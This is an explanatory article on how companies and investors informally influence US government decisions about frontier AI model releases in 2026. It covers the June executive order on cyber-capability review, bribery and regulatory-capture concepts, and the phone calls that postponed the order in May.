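# Informal industry influence on government decisions about frontier AI safety

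## How the US government came to review AI models before release

Informal industry influence on frontier AI safety means attempts by companies, investors and other interested people to sway government decisions about the most capable AI models through channels that leave no record and follow no set procedure, such as phone calls or private meetings. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone has to decide whether each model is released, when, to whom and under what conditions, a choice called the release decision.

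AI developers in the United States used to make release decisions alone. Since the spring of 2026, federal officials have also had a part in these decisions, much of it through private conversations with the companies. A lab with a launch date, a competitor that would gain from a delay, and a bank that hopes for early access all have reasons to contact those officials. Whom they would need to reach depends on how the review works, which has changed several times since it began.

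The government had looked at unreleased models before. President Joe Biden signed an order on safe AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the department's standards agency, NIST, their major new models both before and after public release. These agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and for the next year his administration mostly left the labs alone.

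In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The House Republican Policy Committee warned in a one-page brief for members that such models can find unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them and run complex attacks with little human help. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws, so it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic initially withheld Mythos from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to a limited group of organisations so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Daybreak. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails in June.

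Anthropic had chosen who got the head start, and officials now wanted a say in such choices. Around the time of the Mythos launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, took charge of coordinating the agencies. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of those months.

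### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press).

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses model releases. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a framework. The Department of War was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National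 Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Department (through NIST).

The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that exceeds a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others from the Department of War. The list does not include the Commerce Department, whose centre had been doing the government's testing.

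Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will be covered, and people outside government don't get the chance to comment that they usually have with federal standards. The law firm Ropes & Gray made both points to its clients. Because only cyber ability counts, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered, although officials were also worried about biological weapons.

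The framework is the voluntary part. Under it a developer would be able to do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

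The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to partners, though some early accounts, including Breaking Defense (2026), described them as a period before public release. If a lab planned to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The public might get it in October or later, since the order sets no length for the partner stage. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a one-week review would comply.

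Breaking Defense also reported that there was no opting out of the NSA's oversight. This is true in that the agencies must build and run the benchmark whatever developers think of it. But section 3 does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, and section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause stops agencies from using section 3 to create a licence, but it does not stop an official from telephoning a chief executive to ask for a delay.

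A company may not be entirely free to refuse such a call. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". By July it had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a step that the Congressional Research Service contrasts with the order's voluntary approach. The government is also a customer, and three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. A lab that depends on goodwill in Washington for contracts has reasons beyond the text of section 3(c) to agree to a "voluntary" request.

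### The release chain

Put together, the order and the practice that has grown up around it give a sequence of six steps:

1. The lab tests its own model and decides that it wants to release it.
2. The government tests the model, at the Commerce Department's centre or against the NSA's classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether it is a covered frontier model.
4. The lab and the government choose the trusted partners.
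5. The White House may ask the lab to delay the release, or to stage it by starting with a small group of users.
6. The lab releases the model to the public.

A given model may skip a step or go through two at once. The first step for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the White House request, which the order does not mention.

On 24 June 2026, three weeks after the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that it would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traced the request to conversations with the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, and described it as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials were choosing trusted partners more than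 five weeks before the deadline for the benchmark and the framework, when they would have to specify, in a classified document, which models needed such partners.

Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by 4 August the GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through a version of ChatGPT that meets federal security requirements. Weeks earlier, one of the models had been part of an autonomous cyberattack, so the worry about hacking had a real basis, whether or not officials acted on it well.

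Customer-by-customer approval continued after GPT-5.6. In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to determine which companies could use new frontier models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, added that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, since officials can choose a model's first users without formally approving its release.

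A place on the list is commercially valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Ropes & Gray warned in June of a tiered market in which some companies get the most capable models before others, and businesses that wanted early access soon had trouble finding out how to qualify. Unclear criteria give these businesses more reason to look for someone who can informally recommend them to officials.

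### Who holds each step in December 2026

Labs still control their own tests. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

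On 3 December, company leaders met the chairs of the president's AI task force and agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company is to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and January deadlines apply to control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies helped to set this timetable and will hire the auditors themselves, though the auditors may well find things that a lab's own staff missed.

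Government testing has moved towards the White House and out of public view. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while the agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, whose unnamed sources also said that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to continue testing internally, and in the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

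On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Four weeks later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. That story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The October report came from people still in government, so the general shift towards White House oversight is fairly well supported. The exact terms of the arrangement are not public.

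The centre is in a weak position to resist. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director after two departures in 2026. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress its findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being close to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but now that the reports have stopped, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding has been softened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the country should not have to take AI's effects on "institutional faith".

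Under the order, the NSA's director designates models. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot check which models meet it or why. Tucker (2026) found in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many other details of the new process were still confidential a week after the August deadline.

The choice of partners and the requests to labs are the hardest steps to attribute to anyone, because the people who handled them have left those posts. Under the order, the chief of staff acts through the National Cyber Director. Trump announced on 6 November that Wiles, then chief of staff, would move to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Stephen Miller now holds the post. Two weeks later, National Cyber Director Cairncross was out, reportedly because Miller argued that he lacked the credentials,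 and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him in an acting capacity (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. He made Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission joint heads of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026), told labs to report incidents. It is unclear whether Clayton, Davies, Kratsios or Miller would now make a request like the one about GPT-5.6, though a company with good contacts may know.

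Public release is still the lab's decision in law. In practice a lab makes it after hearing what the White House wants.

### The formal channels

Anyone who wants to affect federal policy can use a formal channel, one that has rules or leaves a record. An agency that proposes a regulation normally publishes the draft and takes written comments. Congressional committees hold hearings, and members question agencies, as they did from August about why CAISI's reports had stopped. Companies employ registered lobbyists, who file regular public reports on their clients and the issues they lobby on. Advisory committees of outside experts meet under rules on public notice and minutes. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one of them, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Courts hear challenges to government action, although the order gives nobody a right to sue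 under it (section 5).

These channels work reasonably well for a regulation or a bill, such as the proposals before Congress to make testing before release compulsory, but they barely apply to decisions about individual releases. The order doesn't provide for public comment on the threshold, a hearing before officials choose the partners, or published notice when the White House asks a lab to wait. The request about GPT-5.6 became public because Altman told his employees about it and reporters found out.

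## What informal influence is and how it differs from lobbying, corruption and capture

Informal influence is an attempt by an interested person to change an official decision by a route that follows no set rules and leaves no record that people outside the conversation can eventually see. A person is interested if the decision could affect their income, job or business, or if someone pays them to pursue a particular result. The influence comes from industry when their stake is in a company that builds, sells, finances or buys AI.

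The definition covers attempts, so a call that changes nothing still counts as informal influence. It also applies whether or not the caller is right. A chief executive who privately warns an official that a rival's model is dangerous may be telling the truth. If the executive gave the same warning at a hearing, the rival could answer it.

### Four test cases

Suppose a lab engineer tells a government evaluator that a benchmark is broken because some of its answer keys are wrong. The engineer's employer cares about the score, and the engineer wants the evaluator to change the benchmark. If the engineer uses a complaints process agreed between the lab and the testing centre, the channel is formal. If the engineer mentions the problem over coffee and nobody writes it down, this is informal influence, even if the benchmark really is broken. The term does not imply that the engineer did anything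 wrong, and the conversation would no longer count as informal influence if someone added a short note about it to the test file.

The clearest case of informal influence is a founder calling the president about a rival's model. The founder gains if the government delays the rival, the public gets no record of the call, and the president can relay the concern to a lab as a request. Trump also received private calls in May 2026, before he postponed the first version of the June order.

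An unpaid friend of the president who has no investments and simply dislikes regulation is harder to classify. He has no stake, so his calls fall outside the definition. This is uncomfortable because his advice could influence a release decision as much as the founder's and is just as hard to check. Counting convictions as an interest would include him, but also every citizen with an opinion. It seems better to call him an informal adviser, meaning someone an official consults without appointing, and to ask separately whether officials should record such advice.

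The last case is a government fellow whose salary comes from a charity concerned with AI safety. When the fellow writes a memo for a supervisor, that is ordinary staff work, kept in the agency's files and subject to its ethics rules. If someone at the charity calls the fellow to ask for a stricter recommendation on a particular model, that call is informal influence, because the charity pays the caller to pursue a result. It is not industry influence, since the caller works for a charity and not a company.

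### Lobbying

A registered lobbyist may have the same private conversation as the founder, but an outsider can at least learn from the lobbyist's filings that a company was lobbying on AI at the time.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) pointed out that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, also give most to their allies, and the typical donation was well under $1,000. One analysis that the paper reviewed found that farm groups increased their donations by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill. Neither buying votes nor changing minds explains this evidence well. Donations this small must have served some other purpose, unless votes were extraordinarily cheap.

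Their own explanation is that lobbying works as a subsidy. A legislator cares about several issues and has too little time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and labour on one of them, which lets the legislator do more of what she already wanted to do. In economic terms, the lobbyist relaxes her budget constraint without changing her preferences.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes persuade people. They wrote about Congress, but their idea applies easily to a small, busy office in the executive branch. An official who already thinks that 30 days of testing is too long may not have time to write the case for a shorter period. A lab can email a draft that afternoon. The draft might change the decision without changing anyone's mind, so anyone who looks for influence only among officials who switched sides will miss it.

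### Bribery and gratuities

A bribe is a payment or other benefit in exchange for an official act, and American courts read "official act" narrowly. The leading case is *McDonnell v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016. While Robert McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, whose company sold a supplement made from a compound found in tobacco. Williams wanted public universities to study it. The governor arranged meetings for him, hosted events and contacted other officials. A jury convicted both McDonnells of corruption, but the Court unanimously vacated the governor's convictions.

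Under the Supreme Court's test, prosecutors must identify a specific matter, such as a lawsuit, a hearing or an agency determination, that involves a formal exercise of government power and is pending, or could lawfully come, before an official. They must also show that the official made a decision or took an action on that matter, or agreed to. Setting up a meeting or calling a colleague is not enough by itself. Pressing another official to perform an official act counts, and so does advising one while knowing that the advice will form the basis for such an act. The Court feared that a broader reading would "cast a pall of potential prosecution" over ordinary dealings between officials and constituents.

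The NSA director's finding that a model is a covered frontier model looks like an official act under this test. Prosecutors would have a bribery case against an aide who took money to press the director for a particular finding, but probably not against one who took it only to get a founder a meeting with the director, though other ethics rules might apply. A White House request that a lab delay a launch is harder to classify, because a phone call asking a company for a favour may not be a formal exercise of power.

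A gratuity is a reward given after an official act. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $13,000 payment to the mayor of Portage, Indiana, from a local company that had sold the city about $1.1 million worth of trucks the year before. The mayor said the money was for consulting. The Court held by six votes to three that the statute he was convicted under covers only bribes, so states and cities are left to regulate gratuities to their own officials. Federal officials still face up to two years in prison for an illegal gratuity and up to 15 for a bribe.

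Neither law touches a founder who rings the president and offers nothing except an opinion.

### Regulatory capture

Capture describes what happens to regulation over time. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. One successful call about one model would therefore not be capture. Anyone who alleges capture should provide:

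- an account of the public interest that others can test and dispute;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss set such a high standard because they thought scholars and journalists had been calling it capture whenever a company benefited. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is evidence only that one well-placed observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but later writers quoted it as proof that they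 had.

The same caution applies to the instruction that stopped CAISI from publishing its test reports in June 2026. Labs may well benefit when outsiders cannot read the results, and there is a decent case that the public loses. But published accounts trace the instruction to officials, and no public evidence shows that a company asked for it, so capture is only a suspicion.

Such suspicions are hard to settle when influence is informal, because the last item on the list requires evidence of what companies did, and private calls leave very little. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they consider false alarms the more common problem. That trade-off seems fair for ordinary rulemaking, which leaves a large paper trail, but it is worse for decisions that a few people make by phone.

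They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They use the term corrosive capture for cases where an industry captures a regulator to weaken rules or their enforcement. In a voluntary review of AI models, corrosive capture might lead to shorter tests or a review threshold that few models reach.

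Sometimes regulators adopt an industry's view without any bargain. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) examined the American agencies that loosened banking rules before the crash of 2007–2009. In 2003 the regulator of national banks proposed overriding some state laws and received more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Kwak conceded that capture was hard to prove. There were plausible arguments at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a policy can turn out badly even if it was a reasonable choice when adopted.

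He suggested that social influences were partly responsible. ProMarket summarises his three mechanisms: regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. A regulator under these influences can sincerely believe that she is weighing the merits. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for proof that firms intended the effect. A friendship that slowly changes an official's outlook would fail their test if nobody meant it to, and it would not be informal influence either, since that also requires an attempt. But it does make the official likely to take the friend's call if the friend later wants to discuss a model.

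### Accusations of capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the main early study of capture in American AI policy. It was done before the government regularly took part in release decisions. The study reports 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. A few interviewees were in Britain and the EU. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most.

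Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers worry about and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and selective release of information in nine. According to the published abstract by Wei and colleagues, seven interviewees mentioned the status of technical experts and executives; one described politicians wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO". Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

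These numbers show what informed outsiders were worried about, not how far any of the methods changed policy, and showing interviewees a list probably prompted some of their answers. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which suggests how hard it would be to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require. No general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviews dealt mostly with legislation.

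Later work has widened the list of methods. In June 2026 Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted them into 27 types. One of these, private meetings outside lobbying and other regulated channels, is close to informal influence. The researchers counted 249 instances in 100 news articles, but the counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they had gathered themselves and in 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The two people labelling each article chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. The types also include exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding privacy law, so an "instance" may be far from capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks instead at public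 comments, which leave a written record.

People on opposite sides of the safety debate accuse each other of capture. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, and their critics say investors are buying weak regulation. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

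In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of spreading fear of AI to obtain rules that it can meet more easily than smaller companies can. The mechanism is plausible, since a former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. Wei and colleagues also say that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable, may set the agenda for regulators. They add that such agenda-setting can be beneficial, and they list Andreessen Horowitz among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

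An accuser's motives don't settle whether the accusation is true. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is easy to show that Anthropic tries to shape regulation, but much harder to show that policy has moved its way at the public's expense. A critic could point to the testing set up in June 2026, but whether such testing harms the public is disputed, and the administration that set it up had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The case against the accelerationists has a similar gap. Their spending is well documented, but the two camps disagree about whether lighter rules cause harm.

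### The argument that informal influence harms release decisions

Informal influence could be common and legal and still do little damage. The argument that it makes release decisions worse has four premises:

1. Deciders hear mainly from one side.
2. The people who call them have a stake in the answer.
3. Nobody outside the conversation can check what the callers said.
4. Mistakes about releases are costly.

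If all four hold, officials will sometimes act on slanted or false claims, and nobody will be able to correct them in time.

Wei and colleagues cite two counts that support the first premise. In 2023, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI, and it accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI. Both counts cover only registered contacts, and no comparable figure exists for unregistered ones such as phone calls.

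The best objection is that industry does not have a single interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from universities, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies as well as AI developers, and it argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Even over a single model release, labs, their rivals and their customers want different things. This weakens the premise that industry acts as one side. But rivals have little reason to mention a danger that all their models share, and when they call officials separately, none of them can rebut what the others said.

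Hardly anyone disputes that the companies contacting officials have an interest in the outcome. The usual defence of these contacts is that labs know their models best, so an official who refused to listen would make worse decisions. This is surely right, because government testers with at most 30 days cannot learn everything that developers learned over months. But officials also have to tell the useful information from the rest. The former staffer in Wei's study recalled experts from a cryptocurrency exchange giving Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers turn to dominant technology companies because they lack the expertise themselves. For the same reason, they will struggle to separate helpful information from points that serve the company. The labs' expertise is a good reason to hear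 from them, but it justifies doing so off the record only where engineers would otherwise hold back, for instance about an unpatched security flaw.

A defender of private calls can object to the third premise that presidents answer to voters, so they may consult whomever they like and let the public judge the results. This objection has some merit, and the justices in *McDonnell* had a similar concern about frightening officials away from the people they represent. But voters can't judge a request they never hear about, as could easily have happened with GPT-5.6. They also have to weigh a release decision together with everything else a president has done. The NSA's director and the White House staff don't stand for election, and Trump, in his second term, cannot run for president again.

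The two sides come closest to agreeing on how much harm mistakes can do. Releasing a model with strong hacking skills too early lets attackers use it before anyone has repaired the flaws it finds, while releasing it too late leaves the people defending hospitals and banks without a tool they need, possibly while attackers use a foreign model that is nearly as good. Speed therefore matters, and a months-long procedure could do more harm than a biased phone call. But writing down who called and what they asked for takes only a few minutes, so urgency is a better argument against hearings and comment periods than against keeping a record.

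## The calls that stopped an executive order in May 2026

President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026, about three hours before it was due to take place. Anonymous officials blamed a phone call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in late March. Trump also spoke around that time to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI models. He signed an almost identical order twelve days after the cancellation.

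### The draft and its backers

The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. By early May, officials were disagreeing in public about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Sacks and Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

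The leaked draft order, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, was much less strict than drug approval. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government a covered frontier model up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and the section setting out this arrangement could not be used to create a mandatory licence.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the wording. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, and the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it too. Companies also took part. *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, described "extensive input from tech industry leaders". *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai,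 Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14 and to put the intelligence agencies in charge of reviews. They largely got the second request, since the draft gave the NSA's director the final say on which models were covered. The draft was therefore partly a product of private conversations with industry, though more companies had a chance to speak in those conversations than in the calls that stopped it.

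OpenAI backed the outlines of the order. The week before, its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters that the company believed in working with the government on AI safety. Anthropic was also in favour, according to Kahn. According to The Daily Beast, a senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to follow the voluntary scheme. A company could agree to this and still push for the shorter period of 14 days.

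### From the briefing to the cancellation

Earlier that week, three of the officials involved in drafting the order briefed Sacks. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director; and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary. According to *Silicon override*, Sacks told them he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window. On Tuesday 19 May, companies received a summary of the order.

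*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. Officials argued late into the night about how much the order would burden the industry. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks began to raise doubts that evening, including a fear that the voluntary scheme would one day become mandatory.

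The same official said that Sacks called the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Trump told reporters that morning that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Some executives were already on their way to Washington. The White House emailed the guests an apology and promised details of a future date.

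Accounts differ on when Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks talked to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. A source in *Silicon override* placed Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the order. Musk wrote on X that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

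The later time seems more likely, because the Post's source and both denials agree on it. The Post's article nevertheless opens by crediting the two men with helping to persuade Trump not to sign. Calls on Thursday afternoon could not have caused an announcement made that morning, but they could have prolonged the postponement. The Post's source said Trump told his staff after these calls that the order could not move forward. The source also said that other, unnamed industry leaders had spoken to Trump before he decided.

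### The arguments against signing

Sacks reportedly made several arguments, and the officials who had worked on the order had replies to some of them:

- **Companies were already cooperating.** This was largely true, since leading labs already let CAISI test their models.
- **Reviews would slow American companies and help China.** Some officials saw a danger in the other direction, that without reviews China could use the new models to attack the United States.
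- **Labs would have to delay small updates.** The drafters answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not be held up.
- **A voluntary review would become compulsory.** Labs might come to need a green light in practice, or a later administration might abuse the system. The drafters answered that a later administration would not be bound by this order anyway.

The last argument is the most serious, and the drafters answered only part of it. A future president could write a new order, but making testing compulsory would be easier if a testing system already existed. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, and that 90 days matters in a fast-moving race. They still thought the order was worth these drawbacks. Without it, they argued, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that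 it set case by case.

The events of June gave both sides some support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, a move that Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Sacks was therefore right to worry about official pressure on labs. But agencies had not yet built the voluntary framework he objected to, so officials evidently didn't need it to apply that pressure.

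### What changed by 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross worked to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. On Monday 1 June, senior officials met at the White House, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, aides finished the text the next morning, and he signed it in private.

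The two texts compare as follows:

| Provision | Draft of May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's place among those consulted | Director of its standards agency, NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Section 3 gives no authority for it | Same |
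| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Same |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA | Same |
| Who selects trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Deadline for the benchmark and framework | 60 days after signing | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Same |
| Crimes committed with AI hacking tools | A priority for prosecutors | Same |

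The remaining differences are small edits, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". The delay also moved the deadline for the benchmark and framework from 20 July to 1 August.

Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. The source also said that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary, applied only to models above a threshold and contained the same licensing clause, word for word. Sacks may have won those points during the drafting, but he can't have won them by calling Trump on 21 May.

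The shorter window was of some benefit to the labs. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so a 90-day review could easily overlap with the next launch. Even this change may owe little to the call, because industry officials had asked for a 14-day window before the postponement, and Sacks had asked at his briefing for the window to be shortened. The change to the Commerce Department's role seems to reflect rank between officials more than a concession to industry.

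Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at a lobbying firm, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war". The think tank CSIS wrote in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that accelerationists "still rule the roost". The two compared the order with different things. Cooksey compared the signed order with the May draft, and little had changed. Both texts were light compared with the compulsory testing that some of Trump's allies wanted. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked for testing and approval before release in an open letter that week.

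### Why Trump changed his mind

Sacks's call most likely triggered the postponement. The White House was sending out invitations on Wednesday, and by the end of Thursday morning, after the call, Trump had told reporters that he had postponed the signing. His public reason, competition with China, also resembled one of Sacks's arguments, but that is weak evidence because officials often raised the subject, as Vance did at a press briefing on Tuesday.

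A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* later quoted aides as saying that Trump himself was perhaps the biggest obstacle to reviving the order. But he presumably disliked regulation just as much when his staff invited the guests and when he signed on 2 June, so that dislike can't explain both reversals. It may explain why one phone call was enough. It would explain more if he had paid little attention to the text until Thursday, because he might then have balked without hearing from Sacks at all.

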